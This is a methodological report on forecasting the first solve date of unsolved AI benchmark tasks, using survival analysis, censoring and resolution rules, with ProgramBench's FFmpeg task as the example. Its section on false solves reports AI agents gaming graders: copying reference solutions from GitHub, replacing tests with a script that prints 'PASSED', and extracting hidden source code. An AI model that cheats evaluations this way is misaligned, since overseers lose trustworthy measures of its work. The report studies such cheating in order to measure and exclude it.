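# Forecasting when an unsolved AI evaluation task will first be solved

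## What a first solve is and why its date is hard to forecast

A first solve is the earliest valid success by any AI system on a given task. A forecast can give a single date for it, but a probability distribution over possible dates is better. Most of the methods come from other fields: the statistics of record-breaking, the theory behind school examinations, and survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study the time until a patient relapses or dies. The most important cases at present are long agentic tasks, which an AI system carries out with tools over many steps.

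One such task is to rebuild FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting audio and video. It is one of 200 similar problems in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). The AI system gets the user documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and has no internet access. It must write source code, in any language, for a new program that behaves as the original does. The original has about 486,000 lines of code. Hidden tests then compare the behaviour of the two programs, and the task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test. FFmpeg has 3,050 tests, and the best score on 10 May 2026 was 5.3%, according to *ProgramBench original results* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's public tables. The forecasting question is when any AI system will first pass all 3,050.

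When Yang and colleagues tested nine models on ProgramBench, none resolved any of the 200 tasks. Within a week of publication a tenth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had resolved one, as Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. By 12 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had resolved 37, according to the leaderboard in Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026). That total doesn't show whether FFmpeg is among the 37. But Vals AI also reports that on each task, at least one model had passed a quarter of the tests, so the best FFmpeg score had risen almost fivefold or more. Someone who saw "0 of 200" in early May and predicted years of failure would have been badly wrong about the benchmark as a whole, but could still be right about FFmpeg.

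### Tasks, agents and runs

A *task* is one problem with a fixed statement and a fixed rule for judging success. A *benchmark* is a published set of tasks that people use to compare AI systems. For example, rebuilding FFmpeg is a task in the ProgramBench benchmark. A benchmark's first solve is the first time any of its tasks is solved, which can happen years before a given task is solved.

An *agent* is an AI model working inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Yang and colleagues put all nine models in the same deliberately minimal scaffold and capped each *run*, meaning one attempt from a fresh start, at 1,000 steps and six hours. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, so evaluators often make several. The research organisation METR launches six per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of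 Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI, another research group, makes three on MirrorCode, a program-rebuilding benchmark it developed with METR. Each of those runs can take up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The usual summary of repeated runs is *pass@N*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If each independent run on a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ runs is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 1%, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

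### First solve, reliable solve and saturation

When people say that AI "can do" a task or that a benchmark "has fallen", they often don't specify which of three events they mean. A *first solve* needs one valid success by any eligible system in any run. A *reliable solve* needs success in at least a stated share of runs, such as 50% or 80%. *Saturation* applies to a whole benchmark and occurs when the best systems' scores are so close together near its ceiling that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

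The dates can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that developers release a stronger system every six months and evaluators give each one 20 independent runs at the same task.

| Release | Success chance in one run | Chance of at least one success in 20 runs | Chance that the task is still unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| July 2027 | 5% | 64% | 29% |
| January 2028 | 20% | 99% | 0.3% |
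| July 2028 | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| January 2029 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

The first solve most likely comes in July 2027. The reliable solve comes in July 2028 if the standard is success in 50% of runs, and in January 2029 if it is 80%. If the task belongs to a benchmark of 50 tasks, two of which are broken, saturation might not come until 2030, when the leading systems all score between 46 and 48. The date of the first solve also depends heavily on how many runs each system gets. With one run per system instead of 20, the task would have a 75% chance of still being unsolved after January 2028, and the median date of the first solve would be July 2028, a year later, even though the systems are the same.

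Real benchmarks have the same gaps. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had agents build complete web products through long series of feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Clark (2026) noted that 17 of the 25 target programs in MirrorCode (68%) had at least one perfect run by July 2026, while The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the best single model's solve rate as 56%. Counting first solves will nearly always make performance look better than a solve rate does, because a task counts as solved after one lucky run.

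The standard example of saturation is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher. A benchmark can also saturate, meaning that it stops separating the best systems, before any system solves its hardest task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, expects ProgramBench to saturate by the end of 2027, by which he means that some very high share of tasks will be resolved, possibly short of 100%, so his forecast could come true with FFmpeg still unsolved.

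### The statistical vocabulary

The *survival function* $S(t)=\Pr(T>t)$ is the probability that a task is still unsolved at time $t$, where $T$ is the unknown date of its first solve. The last column of the table is a survival function, which falls from 82% to 29% to almost zero. A forecast in this form is more useful than a single date because readers can use it to find the median, the date by which a solve has a 10% chance, or any other figure a decision requires.

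The *hazard* is the rate at which a still-unsolved task gets solved in the next short interval: $h(t)\,\Delta t \approx \Pr(T\le t+\Delta t \mid T>t)$. In the table, solves happen only at releases, so the counterpart of the hazard is the third column, which gives each system's chance of success if all earlier systems failed. For the July 2027 system, that chance is 64%. Survival and hazard contain the same information, but the hazard is usually easier to reason about because it isolates what the next system will add.

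*Censoring* is incomplete knowledge of an event's date. When the data end at time $c$ and a task is still open, a forecaster knows only that $T>c$. Claude Opus 5.5 left 163 ProgramBench tasks unresolved in October 2026, and the dates on which it or a successor would resolve them were then unknown. Dropping such tasks and averaging over the solved ones gives a date that is far too early, because the solved ones took the least time to solve.

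A *record* is a result better than all earlier ones in a series, so that $X_n>\max(X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})$. The best scores on FFmpeg are a series of records, which rose from 5.3% in May to at least 25% by October. The first solve is the day the record reaches 100%, so one might forecast it from the size and spacing of earlier records. One difficulty is that the last few percent of tests may be much harder than the first few. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the best rebuilt versions of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's rule.

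The two remaining ideas concern difficulty. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%; in symbols, the length $H$ with $\Pr(\text{success}\mid H)=0.5$. METR popularised the measure, though it warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. *Item response theory* is a model from educational testing that puts task difficulty $b$ and system ability $\theta$ on one scale:

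$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and $a$ sets how sharply the odds change on either side. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied the theory to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The theory appeals to forecasters because they could estimate $b$ for the open task, extend the trend in $\theta$, and find the date when $\theta$ reaches $b$.

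### Where the difficulty lies

Each task has only one first solve, so a forecast of when the FFmpeg task will be solved can be checked against only one event. A weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain against hundreds of days. Statistical evidence about first solves therefore has to come from other tasks, which are less independent than they look because a single model release can probably bring dozens of first solves in the same week. On Vals AI's October leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 had resolved 37 tasks and the runner-up 14, so the runner-up had not resolved at least 23 of the 37. Two hundred tasks may then provide only about as much information about timing as the handful of major releases that the data cover.

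Systems also improve between attempts, so a long run of failures by old systems is weaker evidence about new ones than it would be if the chance of success stayed fixed. Catasta found that the share of public products that agents built successfully in a single attempt rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family. A first success takes about 33 attempts on average at 3% and about two at 53%, so a forecaster could have learned very little about the third release from the failures of the first.

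The tasks that remain open are harder on average than the ones already solved. Yang and colleagues found that models broadly agree on which tasks are hard. Nearly all of them score well on small command-line utilities, and they score badly on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The easier tasks therefore tend to be solved first. Suppose there are 100 tasks, half with a 20% chance of being solved in any month and half with a 2% chance. The average hazard starts at 11% a month. After a year, about three of the easier tasks and 39 of the harder ones are left, and the average hazard has dropped to 3.4%, although no task has become harder to solve. A forecaster who sees only the totals might conclude that AI progress had stalled.

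Improvement makes naive forecasts too late and selection makes them too early, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. ProgramBench went from 0 to 37 solved tasks between 6 May and 12 October, or about seven a month. At that rate, the other 163 would be solved around September 2028. Clark expects saturation by the end of 2027, which in effect assumes that improvement will outweigh selection. The straight-line forecast is almost useless for FFmpeg in particular, since it treats one of the hardest tasks in the set as an average one.

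### Who needs the date

Evaluators need this forecast because a benchmark is useful only while some of its tasks are unsolved, and new tasks take a long time to build. If a replacement suite takes nine months to build, work on it has to start nine months before the old one runs out of unsolved tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the group's expanded task suite as nearly saturated and calls for longer tasks, which are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one human on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, assuming that METR could find a skilled programmer free for a month. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these capabilities were also becoming more difficult to measure.

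AI developers can use these dates to plan when safeguards need to be ready. Many have written frontier safety policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach stated capability thresholds. METR helps companies develop such policies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Governments that put capability thresholds into law can use the dates in much the same way. When a hard task stands in for a dangerous capability, the first solve gives early warning, while a reliable solve is closer to the point at which many people could use the capability. Safeguards take time to prepare, and having them ready a year late is probably much worse than having them ready a year early. The date to plan around is therefore often the one by which a solve has a 10% chance of happening, rather than the median.

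### The order of work

This report first defines the event, since the rest of the forecast depends on what counts as a success, which systems are eligible, and which date is recorded. It then covers the history of past solves, along with the tasks that remain unsolved. Repeated runs can show how close a task is to being solved now, as they have for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. All of this information can be used to fit survival models, models of records and extreme values, and models that compare a task's difficulty with the trend in AI ability. Past forecasts of AI benchmarks help show how far to trust these models, as do backtests, in which a method has to predict past events from earlier data alone. The report then applies the methods in a complete forecast for one hard agentic task.

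## Defining the event: what counts as solved, by whom and on what date

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give dates a year apart for the FFmpeg task, because one counts a lucky run by an unreleased model and the other requires a public model that succeeds half the time. A forecast therefore needs a resolution statement, a written rule that lets a stranger decide later whether and when the event happened.

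### Which runs and systems are eligible

The choice between "any run" and a set success rate matters even where luck plays almost no part. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best single run on FrontierMath solved 29% of problems, but that some model had solved 57% of them in at least one run. The token budget per run matters as well as the number of runs. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch multiplied FrontierMath's token budget by ten in November 2025 because models were increasingly hitting the limit. Results from before and after that month belong to slightly different events.

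Developers test models for weeks before release and never release some of them. If internal models are eligible, the true date comes earlier, but outsiders may learn of it late or not at all. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and it skips some releases for lack of capacity. Public models are therefore the better default for a question that has to be settled. A forecaster who needs early warning of a dangerous capability should forecast the internal date separately, though nobody may ever confirm it.

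A ban on all human help would exclude every system, because somebody always writes the scaffold and the prompt. A workable rule would allow general-purpose software and instructions but forbid hints about the particular task and any intervention once the run has started.

### Which date to record

A success has a run date, a date when the public can first use the model, and a publication date. For example, METR (2026) published its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations date from 23 September, 47 days earlier. If the model had first solved a task in that evaluation, a question closing on 31 October would resolve "yes" by run date and "no" by publication date.

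Using the model's release date alone can date a solve to before anyone had done the task. If someone builds a better scaffold in 2028 and gets a 2026 model to rebuild FFmpeg, the solve would be dated 2026. For a question about public models, using the later of the run date and the release date avoids this.

Grading errors can also change the date of a first solve. On 23 January 2026 Epoch fixed a faulty grader for one problem in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set, and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had already answered it correctly. The first solve therefore dates from the earliest of those runs, although the published scores had shown a failure. Epoch also found an error in the statement of a second problem, so it had to rerun the stronger models, and two of them solved the corrected version. That solve dates from the new run because no valid solve was possible before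 the correction.

### False solves

A false solve is a run that passes the check without doing the task. False solves distort a first-solve date far more than an average score, because one is enough to set the date. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of succeeding on each attempt and a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. FrontierMath's designers made guessing harder by asking for long exact answers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's account, gives the minimum length as about 20 digits.

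Checks on software are easier to pass by accident. The SWE-bench benchmarks ask agents to change real open-source projects, and hidden tests grade the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache in which the tests covered only error handling, so code that stored and retrieved nothing passed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks, stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading submissions. If a forecaster required human approval instead of a test result, the date would probably be later. METR (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-generated changes and found many that passed the tests but that the maintainers would not merge.

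Some agents exploit the scoring. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from the public code host GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of the 351, so about a third of the passes were false, but it could do the rest without copying. That is a good reason to rerun a suspect success with the loophole closed rather than just mark it as a failure. They also showed that the old grader gave full marks to an agent that changed no source code and replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their fix is to copy only the agent's changes into a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and run the tests there.

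METR relies more on reading what the agent did. Language models and keyword searches flag suspect runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and settle the scores. This works less well when a model cheats often. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

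| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and counting them as successes put the estimate far beyond the range where the task suite is reliable. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all of them come from the same runs.

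A resolution statement needs to settle only whether a particular pass depended on cheating, not whether the model tends to cheat. The audit rule in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts every deliberate exploit attempt, including those the agent later reversed. That suits measuring a model's behaviour but is too broad for dating a solve. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, under which an exploit can pass a task only if something the agent left behind defeats the check during grading.

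### False failures

Answer keys can be wrong, and tests can reject correct work. Epoch estimated at FrontierMath's launch that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338 of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so a low error estimate at launch deserves little trust.

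OpenAI's audits found similar problems in programming. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Its reviewers had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark).

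OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives an overall estimate of about 30%. The remaining 70% is better read as the share of tasks whose results can be trusted than as a noise ceiling, meaning a score that no honest system can exceed. The best models had already reached 80.3%. Scores can exceed 70% because OpenAI's "broken" category includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, and because a system can pass an overly strict test by guessing the unstated detail or finding it in the project's public code.

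Broken tasks can often be repaired. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. At least one system solved each of the remaining 642, and the best system solved 99.4% of them. In one task, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No system solved it until engineers added the missing rule, and then all five did. Repairs like this can produce a burst of first solves without progress in AI, so a forecaster should treat a repaired task as a new task that starts on the day of the repair.

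### How an unsolvable fraction limits a forecast

Some tasks stay unsolvable because nobody repairs them or because no solution exists. Let $u$ be the share of such tasks, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that a solvable task has fallen by time $t$. For a task picked at random,

$$\Pr(T\le t)=(1-u)\,F(t)\le 1-u.$$

If 10% of tasks are broken and cannot be solved, the chance that a randomly chosen task has been solved never exceeds 90%. Broken tasks also push back the median solve date. If solvable tasks have a constant hazard and a median of 12 months to the first solve, the median across all tasks is about 14 months.

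| Unsolvable fraction | 50% chance of a solve by | 80% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| 10% | 14 months | 38 months | never |
| 40% | 31 months | never | never |

The average waiting time is infinite whenever $u$ is above zero, so it is no use as a forecast.

The longer a task stays unsolved, the more likely it is to be unsolvable. With $u$ at 10%, a task that is still unsolved after 40 months has a 53% chance of being unsolvable, because 90% of the solvable tasks have been solved by then. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found that defects were concentrated among the unsolved tasks in the development records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass. In 14 of the 125 the benchmark's own reference solution failed, in 8 infrastructure faults caused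 most of the failures, and 4 were passable only through an exploit. For another 21, there was not enough evidence that a solution was possible. Known defects affected 21% of the unsolved tasks but only 4% of all tasks, or 38% and 7% if the 21 doubtful tasks are included. The other 78 looked sound, though for 53 of them the evidence was a single successful run of the reference solution.

A forecaster interested in one task can improve on the benchmark's average by considering whether a competent developer who read only the instructions could reliably pass, a question from the auditing rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). Running the reference solution many times also helps, especially for FFmpeg, which has 3,050 tests. If each test failed at random once in a thousand runs, a perfect program would pass all 3,050 less than 5% of the time.

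Open mathematical problems have no reference solution to run to show that they can be solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that very likely at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate set of unanswered research questions, are unsolvable. The checking programs can confirm that a proposed mathematical object works, but they can't confirm that no such object exists. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checkers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states its conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. This avoids custom checkers but limits the set to conjectures that can be expressed with Lean's existing definitions.

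### Credit for joint work

When people and AI solve a problem together, the date of the first AI solve depends on who gets the credit. On 11 August 2026 Epoch AI marked one of its Open Problems, on the Mathieu group M23, as solved by humans. It was not clear from the authors' accounts that AI had contributed the core ideas, and one author doubted that anyone could separate the human and AI contributions. The next day Epoch provisionally credited AI with another problem, constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, although the reported solution was credited to three people as well as Anthropic's Claude.

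Epoch changed its rule for crediting AI on 16 September. It described the old policy as giving AI credit only for completely autonomous results, which is hard to reconcile with the Hadamard decision. Under the new policy, a "human + AI" label covers problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a two-way split, and it relabelled several problems that people and AI had already solved. A problem could therefore go from being counted as solved by humans to being counted as solved by AI without any new mathematics. Forecasters should write down their own credit rule instead of relying on the benchmark's label on the closing date. They should also say how the forecast resolves if people solve the problem first, since Epoch then removes it.

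### A model resolution statement

People wrote FFmpeg long ago, so the only question about credit is how much help the agent gets. Memory is harder to handle because FFmpeg's source code is public and models have very likely seen it in training. The statement below allows recall, since no evaluator can reliably enforce a ban on it, but bans retrieval during the run. It sets no spending limit because developers often don't publish what a run cost.

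The question is on what date an AI system will first solve the FFmpeg task in ProgramBench, as the task and its hidden tests stood on 5 December 2026. One successful run is enough, however many fail before it, with no limit on tokens, steps, time or money. The model must be open to public use, through a service or as downloadable weights. A success before release counts once the developer releases that same model. People may supply a scaffold and general instructions, but nothing specific to FFmpeg, and may not intervene during the run. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled copy of FFmpeg that it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. Its program may not contain or call the original. ProgramBench's maintainers, or an independent evaluator with access to the hidden tests, must grade the program in a fresh container, and it must pass every test. The grader repeats any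 failed test twice and counts it as passed if both repeats succeed. Tests that the original FFmpeg fails under the same procedure don't count, and if there are more than 150 of these, the question is void. Two people must review the full record of the run. A pass that depended on an exploit is a failure, but a later run with the loophole closed can still succeed. The solve date is the later of the day the run ended and the day the model became public. If a regrade shows that an earlier run had succeeded, the same rule applies to that run instead. For a forecast with a deadline, the solve date must fall on or before the deadline, and the result and review must be public within 90 days after it. Otherwise the task counts as unsolved at the deadline, even if someone has shown that it is impossible.

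## Building the record of past solves: censoring and task selection

To estimate when the FFmpeg task will be solved, a forecaster needs a history of comparable tasks, including those AI failed to solve, with solves dated by the rules in the resolution statement. Public lists of AI achievements mostly omit the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Someone who reads that AI has solved ten open problems can't tell whether it attempted 12 or 1,200.

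### The fields of a usable record

Each task needs one entry for its own dates and a separate entry for each evaluation, so that recording a success in June doesn't overwrite a failure in March.

| Field | What to enter | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Statement, grader and version | A repair looks like AI progress |
| Date published | First day on which outsiders could attempt it | Waiting times have no starting point |
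| Evaluation dates | Every test, including failures | A solve date has no lower limit |
| System | Model, version and scaffold | Nobody can link solves to releases |
| Number of runs | Completed runs, with crashed ones listed separately | One failure looks as informative as twenty |
| Budget | Tokens, money and time allowed per run | A bigger budget looks like a better model |
| Outcome | Valid success, failure or no verdict, plus any partial score | False solves and crashes enter as results |
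| Date withdrawn | Date and reason | Withdrawn tasks vanish or seem to be still open |

Epoch AI's public page for *FrontierMath Erdős* comes fairly close to this. It separates official runs from Epoch's other attempts and from solutions found elsewhere, and it gives the model and date for each of Epoch's own solves. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them.

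The benchmark also shows why the budget needs its own field. An official run allows one attempt per conjecture and at most $300. OpenAI had not yet published prices for its GPT-6 Astra model, so Epoch metered the spending at a cheaper model's prices, and attempts spent almost twice the intended limit. In one attempt, the model disproved Erdős problem 1, a question from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Epoch left this result out of the official score, which was 2 of 68. Under a rule with no spending limit, like the one for FFmpeg, the same run would count as a solve, dated from the model's public release. Anyone who copied only the official scores would record the problem as a failure.

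### Estimating survival when some tasks are still open

A task that is still open when the data end is *right-censored*. The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to use such tasks without inventing dates for them. At each time $t_i$ when at least one task falls, let $n_i$ be the number of tasks that were still open and under observation just before, and $d_i$ the number that fell. Then

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

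In an invented example of ten tasks, AI systems solve five, at 3, 5, 5, 8 and 14 months after publication. The other five are still unsolved when they leave the record, at 6, 10, 14, 20 and 20 months.

| Month | Tasks under observation | Solves | Share that stays unsolved | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.583 |
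| 14 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.4375 |

Seven tasks remain after month 5, but only six are under observation at month 8 because one left at month 6. That task counts only in the first two steps of the calculation. By convention, the task that leaves at month 14 still counts as under observation for the solve in that month. The median is the first time at which survival is 0.5 or lower, which here is 14 months. Averaging only the five solved tasks gives 7 months.

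Ten tasks don't pin the median down, though. Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{SE}(t)=\hat S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{t_i\le t}\frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i-d_i)}}$$

At month 14 the standard error is about 0.17, so the 95% interval for survival runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.78. The 95% interval for the median starts at 5 months and has no upper end within the data. The estimate also stops at month 20, and extending it requires a parametric hazard model, which assumes a shape for the rest of the curve.

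The research project AI Impacts has published an estimate of this kind for unsolved problems. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using data from 2014 that the project updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. At that rate, the expected number of solutions to the 68 Erdős conjectures in three months would have been about 0.1. The actual number was 17, even though Bloom had picked the conjectures for their apparent difficulty.

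Kaplan–Meier aligns tasks by age, so a task's fifth month counts the same whether it fell in 1950 or in 2026. When solvers improve quickly, a curve built from old solves is a poor guide to new ones. The fault lies more in the pooled data than in the estimator. A forecaster should record calendar dates as well as ages, and should distrust any curve based mostly on solves by much weaker systems.

### Vague dates, early exits and rival solvers

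Often the record shows only that a task was open on one date and solved by a later one, which is called *interval censoring*. From ProgramBench's first results in May and the Vals AI leaderboard in October alone, we can tell only that nearly all of the 37 tasks Claude Opus 5.5 resolved were first solved sometime in those five months. Large releases can also obscure when tasks were solved. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the Erdős conjectures at once, but the successful runs could have finished days or months earlier.

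Using the later date for every solve biases the estimate. If someone checked the ten invented tasks only at months 6, 12 and 18, the first three solves would all appear at month 6, the fourth at month 12 and the fifth at month 18. Each unsolved task would count only up to the last check before it left. The estimated median would move from 14 months to 18. A better approach is to enter both ends of the interval and use a version of the estimator that accepts them, such as Turnbull's. Release dates can narrow the interval, since a public model can't have produced a qualifying solve before its release.

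Kaplan–Meier also assumes that tasks which leave the record had the same prospects as those that stayed. Violations of this assumption, called *informative censoring*, are common with benchmarks because evaluators tend to stop testing once a benchmark looks finished. When OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, it also stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. Its audit had found faulty tests, so the tasks still unsolved at that point were much more likely than average to be broken. Treating them as ordinary tasks would make the forecast too early.

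The error can also go the other way. If a developer drops a benchmark because its next model is about to solve most of the remaining tasks, those tasks were unusually likely to be solved soon, so the estimated solve date is too late. When it is unclear why tasks left, a forecaster can still calculate bounds. In the ten-task example, estimated survival at month 14 is 0.4375. It would be 0.30 if the two tasks that left at months 6 and 10 had been solved immediately afterwards, and 0.50 if neither would have been solved by month 14.

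A *competing event* is one that makes the event of interest impossible. Once a person solves an open problem, no AI system can be the first to solve it. Suppose the two tasks that left at months 6 and 10 were open problems that mathematicians had solved. Kaplan–Meier treats them as censored and gives a 56% chance of an AI solve by month 14. That estimate applies only if people leave the problems alone and the two solved problems were no easier or harder for AI than the others. In fact, AI was first on five of the ten tasks, people were first on two, and three were still open, so the relevant estimate of the chance that AI will solve a problem first is 50%.

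Withdrawal by a benchmark's maintainers is also a competing event, and the reason for it matters. The change log for Open Problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes two examples. On 5 March 2026 Epoch removed a problem because it had concluded that no solution would merit publication by itself, and the problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. Epoch later removed a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, numbers from algebra, because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed. Both problems should stay in the record, with the dates and reasons for their removal, because the first looks like an AI success and the second may never be solved.

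Forecasters may have to keep their own record of failed attempts, which a survival estimate needs. Epoch AI tests leading systems on its Open Problems around the time the systems are released, with four runs per problem, and retires each problem that AI solves. But on 27 June 2026 it stopped displaying the failed attempts, so an open problem's page now doesn't show how many systems have failed on it.

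### Tasks that fell before the record began

Some tasks are missing from the record because AI solved them before the tasks were selected. Bloom estimates that AI systems had solved between three and five Erdős problems of the benchmark's calibre before August 2026. A full history of AI and hard Erdős problems would include these, but the benchmark's 68 problems were chosen because they were still open. This is called *left truncation*. Unlike a censored task, which appears in the record with an incomplete date, a truncated task doesn't appear at all.

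Suppose AI systems start attempting ten problems at month 0 and solve four in the first year. Someone then builds a benchmark from the remaining six, and three of those are solved in the second year. A forecaster who sees only the benchmark and measures time from month 0 will conclude that half of such problems remain unsolved after two years, when the true figure is three in ten. Delayed entry corrects this error by counting each task as under observation only from the date it joined the record. This gives a correct but narrower estimate, that half of the problems still open at month 12 were also open at month 24. No adjustment can recover what happened in the first year from the benchmark alone.

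A forecast about a task that is open now should usually use the narrower estimate. The comparison tasks must also have been open when they entered the record, and must have been about as old and as hard as the task being forecast. This match is difficult to establish when builders chose the comparison tasks because models at the time failed them.

### How builders and forecasters choose tasks

The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions across more than a hundred subjects. The organisers tested each candidate question on several frontier models before any human reviewed it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed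 this filter, and reviewers cut these to the final 2,500. On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers attribute these low scores partly to the exam's design.

Builders who keep only the tasks a model fails will keep the hard ones, but also some that the model failed by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tasks, and the current model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks and a 1% chance of solving each of the other 500. The builders run the model once on each task and discard the tasks it solves.

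| Stage | Tasks with a 50% chance | Tasks with a 1% chance | Average chance of success in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 500 | 500 | 25.5% |
| Left after one run | 250 | 495 | 17.4% |
| Left after ten more runs | fewer than 1 | 448 | 1.0% |

The model's recorded score on the 745 remaining tasks is zero by construction. Ten more runs of the same model would solve about 297 of them, or 40%, without any progress in AI. A forecaster who treated the zero as the model's true success rate would predict those solves much too late. Extrapolating that rate of solving to the 448 tasks still open would then give dates that are much too early, because almost all of those tasks would be the hardest ones.

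Real filters show the same effect. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores on their finished exam to noise, since a model can fail a question in one run and answer it correctly in another. They warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. In the Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra proved conjectures 548 and 571 once each in three attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt was one in three, screening with a single attempt would have kept each conjecture as "unsolved by AI" two times out of three. Other conjectures look much harder. The model completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 others, 172 attempts in total, and solved none.

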